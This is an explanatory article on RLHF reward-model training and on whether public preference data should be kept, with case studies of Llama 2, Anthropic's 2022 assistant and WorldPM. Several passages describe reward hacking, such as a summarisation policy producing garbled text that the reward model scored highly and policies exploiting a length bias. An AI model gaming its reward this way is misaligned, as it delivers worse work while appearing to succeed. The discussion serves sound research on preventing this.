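# Keeping public preference data and pretraining text in the training mixture during RLHF

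## How reward models are trained, and where old data can be kept

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers collect these judgements, train a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models trained with RLHF. Developers use RLHF when quality is a matter of human judgement, such as whether an explanation is clear. When a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, they can reward correctness directly.

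Developers usually collect preference judgements in rounds, and in each round they have to decide what to do with labels from earlier rounds, public datasets, and the text on which the language model was pretrained. Meta kept public preference data in the mixture throughout for its 2023 Llama 2 models, reasoning that the data could help the reward model generalise and prevent reward hacking, but it gave no comparison that isolates the effect. The possible effects of such data depend on where in the training process developers add them.

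### One round, with numbers

A round starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This model can continue text but does not reliably answer requests, so developers first fine-tune it on prompts paired with good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next they sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person to label the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair.

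A team at OpenAI did this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). One of the posts came from a tenant whose landlord had left a fridge broken for a month. Suppose one summary says the fridge was broken for a month, another leaves out how long, and the labeller picks the first.

The reward model is the model that developers train on such pairs to give a response a score. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) It often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with labels, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Under it, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

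P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r the score. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make this loss small on average over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the fuller of the two fridge summaries scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.2. The gap is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the fuller summary 73% of the time. The labeller did prefer it, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 1.31. The correction to the gap would have been 2.7 times as strong, because its size equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen (0.73 instead of 0.27).

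*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, notes that the same principle underlies chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) put one point of reward-model score at about 174 Elo points.

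In the last step developers train the language model itself, which from here on goes by the name of policy. It writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score does not count in full. Developers subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs move away from those of its starting model:

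reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces response y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The OpenAI team said they used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

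The size of the KL penalty varies widely. The team's final policy with 6.7 billion parameters ended at a KL divergence of 14 with β at 0.05, for an average deduction of 0.7 points. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100, which kept the deduction under 0.1, and they suspected they could have done without the penalty.

### Why the rounds repeat

People label responses from the current version of the model. Policy training then changes the model, so the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training set, a problem called distribution shift.

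According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model that cannot reproduce human judgement exactly will, even with unlimited data, be the best approximation only for responses from the policy that supplied the training pairs. Its errors can be large on responses that policy rarely produces, and policy training makes such responses more common. Training may therefore miss the best policy however many labels developers buy at the start.

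The 2017 video game experiments, using 5,500 simulated labels, compared runs that gathered labels throughout training with runs that gathered them all at the beginning. On Pong, training only on early labels sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

The OpenAI team trained a series of summarisation policies against one reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and had labellers compare the output with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. At a KL divergence of 250, the summary of a post about a fridge repair began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and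 ended with a misspelt plea for help. The summaries of posts about a gymnastics hobby and a job search used much the same words.

This example involves distribution shift, reward hacking and overoptimisation, which are easy to confuse. The first is distribution shift, since none of the optimised policies behind that reward model's training pairs had a KL divergence much above 3. In reward hacking, the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model without giving better responses. Overoptimisation is the measured form of reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, as the curve from the labellers' comparisons shows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also treats overoptimisation as a special case of reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter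 definition, under which only the part of the curve where true reward falls would count.

The usual remedy is to collect more labels from the labellers after a certain amount of policy training, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Doing this too early wastes information in the existing labels, while doing it too late lets the policy drift to where the reward model is unreliable. Each cycle of collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy is called a round.

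Preference pairs are on-policy data if their responses come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. Pairs that existed before the current policy are offline data, which is often public and often contains other models' responses. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert describes on-policy pairs as the best ones to train on, though he concedes that the evidence for needing them is poorly documented. They are also expensive, which gives developers a reason to keep using data they already have. Lambert says that a typical contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and that a small one costs around $500,000.

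Keeping old or public preference pairs might improve the coverage of a reward model's training data, meaning how well the data represents the kinds of response the model will have to compare. This is a better reason to keep them than saving money. A response can be unfamiliar to a reward model even if it doesn't come from a newer policy. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how American presidential elections work, with two human-written answers. One admitted ignorance, and the other was fluent but gave the wrong number of electors. The models strongly favoured the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had trained the models only on model-written responses, which left human-written ones out of the data's coverage.

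If adding preference pairs helps, it will probably be because of what they cover rather than how many there are. In the idealised model of Aouad and colleagues, the true improvement that labels can support grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels.

### Where old data can enter

Everything so far assumes a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the best policy under a KL penalty is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

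r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. This leaves the earlier loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the score, and developers can minimise it by adjusting the policy directly. If β is 0.1 and the policy has raised the log-probability of the fuller fridge summary by 5 and lowered that of the other by 5, the gap is 1.0, which again implies a 73% probability that the fuller summary is preferred.

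Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public preference datasets this way, but recognized that it is a problem that the response pairs come from another model. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune their own starting model on the chosen responses, which reduces the distribution shift between the two models.

With DPO included, old data have five places to go.

| Place | Old data | What they change directly |
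|---|---|---|
| Reward model's training set | Pairs from earlier rounds or public datasets, together with new pairs | The scores |
| Earlier training stage of the reward model | Large public sets of pairs, before any new ones | The starting point from which the reward model learns the new pairs |
| Policy's updates | Pretraining text, with the next-token loss | The policy only |
| Extra text-generation loss in the reward model | Ordinary text, or the chosen responses | The internal features from which the reward model computes its scores |
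| DPO | Old or public pairs | The policy, with no separate reward model |

Two of these uses look similar because in both a developer trains a reward model on a mixture of old and new pairs. In pooled retraining, the developer trains a new reward model each round on all the pairs together. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early example, the team trained each reward model on all the labels they had collected so far. Adding up their published counts gives about 10,800 labels for the first model and 64,700 for the last, of which about 47,100 had already been used to train the previous model. Older comparisons therefore carried nearly three quarters of the weight in the final loss.

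A fresh reward model has nothing to forget, so including old pairs only changes which scoring function fits best. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the theoretical point that, even with unlimited data, the reward model that minimises the loss depends on the distribution of training pairs. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap gives some idea of when old pairs do harm. If the model already ranks an old pair correctly by a gap of 4, the gradient's magnitude is only about 0.02, so easy old pairs have little effect beyond adding computing time. If an old pair's label conflicts with current judgements, the gradient stays close to its maximum magnitude of 1. When pairs from another source lower accuracy on the data that matter, this is called negative transfer.

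The OpenAI team worried that such conflict could arise if their labellers' standards gradually changed. To check, they included comparisons between a baseline model's summary and a human-written one in most batches, and found that the labellers' preference stayed roughly constant. This supports pooling the data in their project. The same check would be harder for a public dataset, whose labellers may have worked years earlier from different instructions.

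*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes three options for a developer with several rounds of preference pairs: train the reward model on the latest round only, pool all the rounds, or sample from each.

Replay mixes old examples into the continued training of the same model so that it does not lose what it learned from them. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model in every round on pairs that compare the new policy with the previous one, together with pairs from the first iteration. The researchers hypothesized that the first-iteration pairs help prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data, but expected them to be less useful for capturing the improved policy's responses. This benefit would not carry over to pooled retraining, where no earlier training is at risk,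 and a failure of pooled retraining would not count against replay.

Old examples can also be mixed into the policy's updates. When these examples are pretraining text, trained on with the usual next-token loss, the technique is called pretraining replay. It can preserve the policy's general language skills. It may also keep the policy closer to ordinary prose and so make it less likely to exploit some of the reward model's errors, but it does not correct those errors. If the OpenAI team had mixed Reddit posts or encyclopedia articles into the updates of their summarisation policy, the reward model would still have given the garbled fridge summary the same high score. So an improvement in the policy after such mixing is not evidence that public preference pairs make a better reward model.

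## Llama 2: public preference data kept through every round

Meta released its Llama 2 language models in July 2023, along with chat versions trained with RLHF, called Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta assembled the reward models' training data and why it never dropped the public preference pairs it started with.

### Fourteen weekly batches and seven public datasets

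For each comparison, one of Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/ unsure". The responses came from two variants of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness, which made the pairs more diverse. Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they wrote prompts they thought might provoke an unsafe response and chose the safer of the two responses.

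Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first contained 5,561 and the last 249,356, because Meta took on more annotators and they worked faster with practice. The last three batches made up 45% of the total. Annotators compared responses from the latest versions of the policy, which Touvron and colleagues considered important for limiting distribution shift. Meta still kept the earlier batches, much as Anthropic had pooled its rounds of labels the year before.

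As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators more often found the two responses nearly equal, and Meta asked them to move from simple prompts to harder ones. The earlier batches therefore contain more clear-cut comparisons. Responses also grew longer, from an average of 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. So Meta's own labels covered a range of policies and difficulties before it added public data.

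The public pairs came from seven datasets:

| Dataset | What the pairs compare | Pairs | Share of public pairs | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Answers on question-and-answer sites | 1,038,480 | 69.1% | 240 |
| OpenAI Summarize | Summaries, mostly of Reddit posts | 176,625 | 11.8% | 35 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Replies in a conversation with an assistant | 122,387 | 8.1% | 88 |
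| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | Reddit comments | 74,882 | 5.0% | 139 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Replies to attempts to provoke harmful output | 43,966 | 2.9% | 46 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | Machine-made answers to instructions | 33,139 | 2.2% | 110 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | Answers researched on the web | 13,333 | 0.9% | 189 |

These rows add up to 1,502,812. Subtracting Meta's own pairs from the total of 2,919,326 stated by Touvron and colleagues leaves 1,501,235. The two figures differ slightly, so the public total is best given as about 1.5 million.

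None of the seven datasets contains a response from Llama 2-Chat, so all of them are offline data. StackExchange and SHP make up nearly three quarters of the public pairs. In both, people wrote the texts and other users' votes supplied the preferences. These human-written texts could fill the gap in coverage that Bai and colleagues suspected in reward models trained only on model-written responses. But during policy training, Meta's reward models only had to score Llama 2-Chat's responses, and it isn't obvious how much training on forum answers helps with that. Voting on a forum also involves a different kind of judgement from comparing two responses under Meta's guidelines, as its annotators did.

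### Two mixing recipes

Meta tried various proportions of public data and its own, and settled on different ones for two reward models. If it had combined all the data, the public pairs would have outnumbered its own by about 270 to 1 after the first batch and 3 to 1 after the ninth, and the two would have been roughly equal only by the fourteenth.

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 because helpfulness and safety can conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to rip off customers is safe but doesn't give the user what they asked for. Touvron and colleagues thought a single model might not learn both standards well. During policy training, the reward was the safety model's score if the prompt carried a safety tag or that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness model's score otherwise.

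For the safety model, 90% of the mixture was safety data, made up of all of Meta's safety pairs and all of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. The other 10% was helpfulness data, some from Meta and some public. Touvron and colleagues found that this 10% especially helped accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe. That makes sense, because when both responses are safe, the annotator must choose on other grounds, probably often helpfulness. Such pairs made up 47% of Meta's safety data.

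They gave no figure for the gain, and these pairs remained difficult. The safety model agreed with annotators on 56.9% of them, compared with 94.3% of the pairs in which only the preferred response was safe. The gain also can't be credited specifically to public data, since the same 10% included Meta's own helpfulness pairs. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a July 2023 newsletter analysis, said that Meta had kept Anthropic's harmlessness data "without much explanation".

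The helpfulness recipe is harder to reconstruct. Meta combined all its helpfulness pairs with "an equal parts of the remaining data", sampled uniformly from its safety pairs and the public datasets. This could mean that helpfulness pairs made up half the mixture, and that the other half was either a random draw from everything else or an equal split between safety pairs and public pairs. It could also mean that all three kinds had equal shares.

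The likely number of safety pairs is some evidence for the random draw. Meta did not publish how its 1,418,091 pairs divide between helpfulness and safety. If helpfulness and safety each made up a third of the mixture, Meta would have needed at least as many safety pairs as helpfulness pairs, or about 709,000, to avoid repeating any. If safety made up a quarter, it would have needed about 473,000. In a separate experiment on the amount of safety data, Touvron and colleagues used roughly 900,000 helpfulness samples and 100,000 safety samples. Those samples may not have been preference pairs, but if the pairs divided in a similar ratio, Meta had too few safety pairs for either mixture without repeats. Repeats seem unlikely because Meta trained its reward models for a single pass over the data after finding that longer training could lead to overfitting.

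With a random draw and the same nine-to-one division, public pairs would have made up about 46% of the helpfulness model's training set, and StackExchange alone about 32%. Under the other two readings, the public share would have been a quarter or a third. Under all three, public data made up a large part of the final reward model's training set, long after Meta had more than a million labels of its own.

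### The reasons Meta gave

Touvron and colleagues first used the public datasets to get the reward models started while their own labels were still coming in. They acknowledged that the reward model was meant to learn people's preferences about Llama 2-Chat's responses in particular, which would be a reason to drop the public pairs later. But they did not observe negative transfer from these pairs in their experiments, so they kept them because the pairs "could enable better generalization for the reward model and prevent reward hacking".

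Meta reported that it had observed no harm from keeping the public data, but said only that doing so "could" have benefits. Interconnects also wrote that Meta kept the data for later models because it had seen no negative transfer.

Even the lack of harm is hard to assess, because Touvron and colleagues did not say which mixtures they compared, on which test sets, or how many of their own labels they had at the time. Meta might have gained from almost any additional data when it had 5,561 labels, but might have gained nothing or lost a little when it had 1.4 million. The public pairs could also have been harmless because most were too easy to change the reward model much.

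A comparison with and without public pairs would have settled part of this. The appendix to the Llama 2 report includes two comparisons that each change one part of the reward model's training, but both concern the loss function. In one, Meta added a margin to the loss, which required a larger gap between the scores of two responses when the annotator strongly preferred one. Average accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test set rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with a small margin and 62.9% with a large one. In the other, Meta added a term that trained the safety model to recognise unsafe responses. Its average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 64.5%, and the share of unsafe responses it caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Interconnects saw no sign of a reward model or dataset release, so outsiders could not easily test whether the public data also added half a point of accuracy.

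The training mixture for Meta's helpfulness reward model included data from Anthropic Helpful and SHP, so the model's higher accuracy on those two public test sets may not show better generalisation. Its ranking matched the label on 72.0% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful and 80.0% from SHP, compared with 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness test set.

Two older reward models that Meta tested for comparison show how much this matters. One was Stanford's SteamSHP-XL. According to ATYUN's *SteamSHP-XL*, a copy of its model card, the developers trained it on SHP, which draws on 18 Reddit communities, and on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The other was an Open Assistant model, though Meta did not specify which version. The card for OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* lists WebGPT, Summarize, Synthetic GPT-J and both Anthropic sets as the training data for the whole series. The table gives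 accuracy in per cent, and an asterisk marks sources whose pairs were in the model's training data.

| Reward model | Meta Helpfulness | Meta Safety | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless | OpenAI Summarize | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8* | 34.2 | 54.7 | 75.7* |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7* | 68.4* | 71.7* | 55.0 |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2* | 62.8* | 72.0* | 71.0* | 75.5* | 80.0* |

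Both older models did well on sources they had trained on, but on the others they scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing. SteamSHP-XL's 34.2% on Anthropic Harmless is probably so low because a model trained to favour helpful answers will often favour a harmful one over a refusal. Meta's helpfulness model has an asterisk in every column, so its high accuracy shows that one model can learn several sources at once, but not how it would do on responses from a source it had never seen. Meta could have tested this by training the model on every source except SHP and then evaluating it on SHP.

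The Open Assistant row also gives a rough idea of how well a reward model trained only on public data would predict the preferences of Meta's annotators. Its accuracy on Meta's two test sets was about 54%, lower than the 58% that GPT-4 reached when Meta asked it to choose the better answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to public data because the Open Assistant model was much smaller than Meta's largest reward models and many of Meta's test pairs were close calls. Meta's own helpfulness model reached 80.7% where annotators thought one response significantly better, but only 54.7% where they were unsure. Still, these results suggest that public pairs contained rather little information about what Meta's annotators were judging.

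A later experiment comes closer to the comparison that Meta left out. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) describes three reward models, each trained on 10,000 preference pairs. The first model used only counselling pairs, the second used pairs from HelpSteer2, a general dataset, and the third used an equal mix of the two. The researchers tested the models on counselling pairs and on RewardBench, a public benchmark with more general pairs.

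The mixed model was right on 95.8% of the counselling pairs, compared with 96.3% for the model trained only on counselling data. On RewardBench it was right on 89.6%, compared with 74.5% for the counselling-only model and 88.8% for the model trained only on general data. The mixed model's probabilities were also more reliable on RewardBench, with an average calibration error of 0.037 instead of 0.127. Because all three training sets were the same size, the gain must have come from what the general pairs covered. The small loss on counselling might not be negative transfer, since the mixed model was trained on only half as many counselling pairs.

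This is decent support for Meta's guess about generalisation. But Meta would probably have gained less, because its pairs already covered conversations on many subjects, whereas counselling is a narrow field. The experiment also measured accuracy on fixed sets of pairs and did not train a policy against any of the reward models, so it provides no evidence about reward hacking.

Meta also started with public data for supervised fine-tuning, the step before RLHF, but unlike the public preference data, it did not keep it. It found many of the third-party datasets not diverse enough and too low in quality, particularly for dialogue, so it set aside millions of examples and collected 27,540 of its own. Touvron and colleagues wrote that results "notably improved".

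Public data might hurt supervised fine-tuning but not reward model training because the two steps use responses differently. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the response it is given, so a clumsy response teaches it to write clumsily. The reward model learns only which of two responses is better, and that label can be correct even when both are clumsy. Touvron and colleagues made the related point that people can judge writing that is better than anything they could write themselves, but they did not offer it as an explanation for treating the two kinds of public data differently. They also reported what happened when they left public data out of fine-tuning, but not what happened when they left it out of reward model training.

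### Watching for reward hacking

Meta also used public data to check its main reward models. It chose between versions of Llama 2-Chat partly by their scores from the latest of these models, and Touvron and colleagues worried about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They therefore trained a separate, more general reward model on a range of public datasets. If the policy had been exploiting an error in the main reward models, its score from them would have kept rising while its score from the general model stalled or fell. They reported that they had not yet seen any such divergence.

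This check misses errors that both reward models share. Suppose StackExchange users tend to vote for long answers. If both the main helpfulness model and the general model learned from those votes to reward length, a policy that padded its answers would score higher on both. Keeping public pairs in the main model's mixture made such shared errors more likely. It might have been better to keep some public datasets out of that mixture and train only the general model on them. The general model may also have scored Llama 2-Chat's responses inaccurately, if it was anything like the Open Assistant model. Meta did not publish the general model's accuracy or the scores used in the comparison.

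Even if there was no reward hacking, its absence can't be attributed to the public pairs, because fresh labels and a KL penalty were also in place. Touvron and colleagues suggested that repeatedly updating the model may have helped prevent divergence. Each new batch of labels covered responses from recent versions of the policy, so annotators could mark down a trick soon after the policy learned it. They also used a KL penalty, with β at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, and said that it reduced reward hacking.

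On a test set of prompts, human ratings on a seven-point scale rose along with the reward models' scores, so the scores still tracked quality. GPT-4 also preferred the latest Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons, a smaller advantage than Meta's own reward models had given it. Touvron and colleagues expected this gap, since their reward models could be biased in favour of their own policy. Mild overoptimisation would produce such a gap, but so could other causes, such as GPT-4's preferences differing somewhat from those of Meta's annotators.

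Meta reported no direct test of this conjecture, so its claim about reward hacking remains a reasonable guess. A direct test would require training one reward model with the public pairs and one without, training a policy against each until both policies had moved equally far from the starting model, and asking people to compare the responses. Theorists have since formally modeled the mixing of offline and on-policy pairs, and Meta relied mainly on the newest labels when it trained the policies for Llama 3.

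### How RLHF-V3 got worse at rhyming

The best example in Llama 2 of old data helping concerns the policy. Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4 it used only rejection sampling, a simpler method than PPO. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring response as if a person had written it. Meta sampled from its 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on the same selected responses.

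Up to V3, each version learned only from the winning responses of the version immediately before it, so V3 learned only from V2's. The models kept improving overall, but V3 struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming lines in poems. Touvron and colleagues noticed this by reading the output and described it as forgetting.

From then on they added the best responses from all earlier versions, including those used for V1 and V2. They reported that this dealt with the problem and considerably improved performance, but they gave no figures. It is therefore hard to say how large the loss was, whether other abilities had suffered too, or how much of the improvement a better reward model and more prompts would have produced anyway.

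This is replay for the policy. The old examples were the policy's own earlier responses, and they demonstrated a skill that the newest batch no longer taught well. It may not be replay in the strictest sense, because Touvron and colleagues mention in passing that each new RLHF version started from the base model. If so, V3 never had V1's skill at rhyming because its training set contained too few good rhymes. Adding older responses put them back, much as pooled retraining does for a reward model.

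In either case, the remedy used no public data or old preference labels, and it didn't change the reward model's scores. This shows that a policy trained only on the latest responses can lose an ability, but not whether a reward model with more than a million recent labels still needs StackExchange data.

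## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: public data first, then pooled rounds

Anthropic used much the same forum data as Meta, a year earlier, but at a different stage of training. It trained its reward models first on public preference pairs, then only on its own labels, which it pooled from round to round.

### Eight million public pairs before the first label

The public stage comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Human labels on a model's responses are expensive, but websites hold millions of judgements people have already made for other reasons. The team therefore trained reward models first on ordinary text, then on public preference pairs, and finally on a small set of human labels for the target task. They called the middle step preference model pretraining.

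They built the pairs from three sites:

- **Stack Exchange (5.8 million pairs).** Each answer got a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus one point if the person who asked had accepted it. An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and one with a single upvote scores 1. Two answers to the same question with different scores make a pair.
- **Reddit (1.1 million).** The two texts are comment threads under one post that differ only in the last comment. The thread whose last comment has more upvotes counts as better.
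- **Wikipedia (1.4 million).** When an editor undid suspected vandalism, the restored section counts as better than the vandalised one.

Stack Exchange supplied about 70% of the total, almost exactly its share of Meta's public pairs.

Forum votes are an imperfect guide to what an assistant should say. Askell and colleagues got better results from them by pairing each answer with both a "good" and a "bad" tag, instead of training the model to rank answer A above answer B. The model had to prefer A tagged "good" to A tagged "bad", and B tagged "bad" to B tagged "good". After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models pretrained with the tags were on average 5 points more accurate than models pretrained on the rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points.

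Their explanation is that a model that has learned a forum's ranking must unlearn whatever conflicts with the new labels. They tested this by pretraining models on an arbitrary order of 676 artificial symbols with between 10 and 640 random swaps, then fine-tuning them on the original order. Models pretrained with more swaps needed more fine-tuning data, and beyond some point they did worse than a model without the pretraining. So negative transfer can occur even when the old data come first and all the later labels are correct.

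Pretraining on the pairs with the score loss alone typically did more harm than good. It helped when the loss also included a next-token term on the better text in each pair, perhaps because a model trained only on the score loss can rely on trivial features such as length.

With both changes in place, they fine-tuned on OpenAI's summary comparisons, a common-sense test called HellaSwag, and five sets of ethical judgements. With 500 pairs, the public stage clearly raised average accuracy in models above about a billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

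The content of the public pairs also mattered. In one variant, the team replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model. Pretraining on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to the summaries, both of which contain model-written text. It had no consistent advantage on the ethics sets, which are all human-written.

### Why this isn't the same as keeping public data

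Bai and colleagues put every reward model for the 2022 assistant through this stage. They eventually had about 162,000 labels of their own, which the public pairs outnumbered by roughly 50 to 1. If the two had been pooled at that ratio, the labels would have had little influence. Meta, which did pool its data, had to choose the proportions with some care. Anthropic didn't have to, because it finished training on the public pairs before it began training on its own labels. Forum votes that conflict with crowdworkers' judgements are therefore absent from the final stage of Anthropic's training, whereas in Meta's mixture they influence the model until the end.

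The drawback is that nothing in the final stage preserves what the models learned from the public pairs. The fluent but wrong answer about presidential elections, which Anthropic's reward models overrated, may be an example. Bai and colleagues blamed a lack of human-written responses in the training data, but the same models had earlier trained on millions of pairs of human-written texts. Either the models had mostly lost what they learned from those pairs, or the pairs had never included anything much like a fake web search with the wrong number of electors. Both explanations give reason to doubt that an early public stage provides the protection Meta hoped to get by keeping public pairs throughout.

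### Fifteen million pairs, and a shrinking head start

Askell's tests used small sets of labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *WorldPM* (2025).

They first compared forums. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange reached 84.4% on RewardBench. The same number of pairs gave 77.0% from Reddit and 69.0% from Quora. Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, although most of the benchmark is unrelated to mathematics. These results make Meta's heavy use of Stack Exchange look more sensible.

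They then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, with results that depended on the kind of judgement:

- Models of every size got steadily better at spotting planted errors and answers that were well written but off the point.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the largest model improved across the board and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, on none of the tests.
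- On tests of what people or AI judges happened to like, more data brought no clear improvement at any size.

The planted errors matter most for reward hacking, because a policy can learn to write more polished wrong answers if the reward model scores them highly. Wang and colleagues suggest that such weaknesses may come from too little training data.

Forum users tend to vote for longer answers, and the models relied on length even more than the voters did. Very early in training, one model was right on 82% of pairs where the better answer was longer, but on only 57% where it was shorter. The 57% figure rose slowly with further training. A modest amount of forum data could therefore teach a reward model a bias toward length that a policy can exploit, and weakening that bias might take much more forum data.

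To measure how much the forum stage helps, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on three preference datasets, with and without that stage first. The table gives the average change in accuracy across their 18 reward-model tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Change, 7B model | Change, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 | +2.6 points | +3.3 points |
| UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | +1.2 points | +1.4 points |
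| RLHFlow | about 800,000 | +1.3 points | +0.3 points |

For the larger model, nearly all of the benefit is gone by 800,000 pairs. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so size may not fully explain this, but the pattern agrees with what Askell found between 500 and 5,000 pairs. A developer with more than a million labels of its own would probably gain little from a forum stage, at least in average accuracy.

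Wang and colleagues also trained policies, which makes their study one of the more informative comparisons of reward models with and without public pairs. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's internal preference data, one with the forum stage beforehand and one without, and then trained a 32-billion-parameter policy against each. The policy with the forum-trained reward model scored higher on all eight benchmarks. Coding rose from 56.6 to 64.5, creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1, and open question answering by only 1.1 points. It is unclear from these final scores whether the better policy had hacked its reward less or had learned from more accurate rewards.

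Wang and colleagues acknowledged that adding forum data brought the steadiest improvements on questions with right answers, where reward models are less needed because developers can now often check answers by rule. Developers still need reward models for matters of taste, where the forum data helped least. For those, the team put more hope in better ways of collecting and modelling preferences than in more pretraining.

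Other researchers have extended the early stage to data without any human preference labels. *GRAM* (2025) pretrains a reward model on unlabelled data, and *GRAM-R²* (2025) uses the model's own predictions as labels for more training. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fine-tunes its reward model on 150,000 hand-labelled examples, most of whose prompts come from public preference datasets. The researchers added a third response from a recent model to each of the old pairs and had annotators rank all three afresh. This keeps the prompts and updates the judgements, which may be wise because *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that simply adding more public pairs doesn't keep improving a reward model.

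### Three phases of labels in one pool

After training on public data, Anthropic's reward models trained on crowdworker labels from three phases. The last column shows how often the final reward model, trained on all three phases, agreed with crowdworkers on test pairs from each phase.

| Phase | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
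| Base | A language model before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection-sampled | The same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | RLHF policies, updated roughly every week for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

Anthropic used rejection sampling here only to show crowdworkers better responses. Unlike Meta, it didn't fine-tune the policy on the selected responses.

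Anthropic ran the online phase because its reward models became unreliable at high scores. A reward model is well calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring response as often as it predicts. Anthropic's models were well calibrated on ordinary pairs. But when Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

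Anthropic gave three reasons for the fall in accuracy: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be right less often on pairs with similar scores, so the fall doesn't by itself prove poor calibration.

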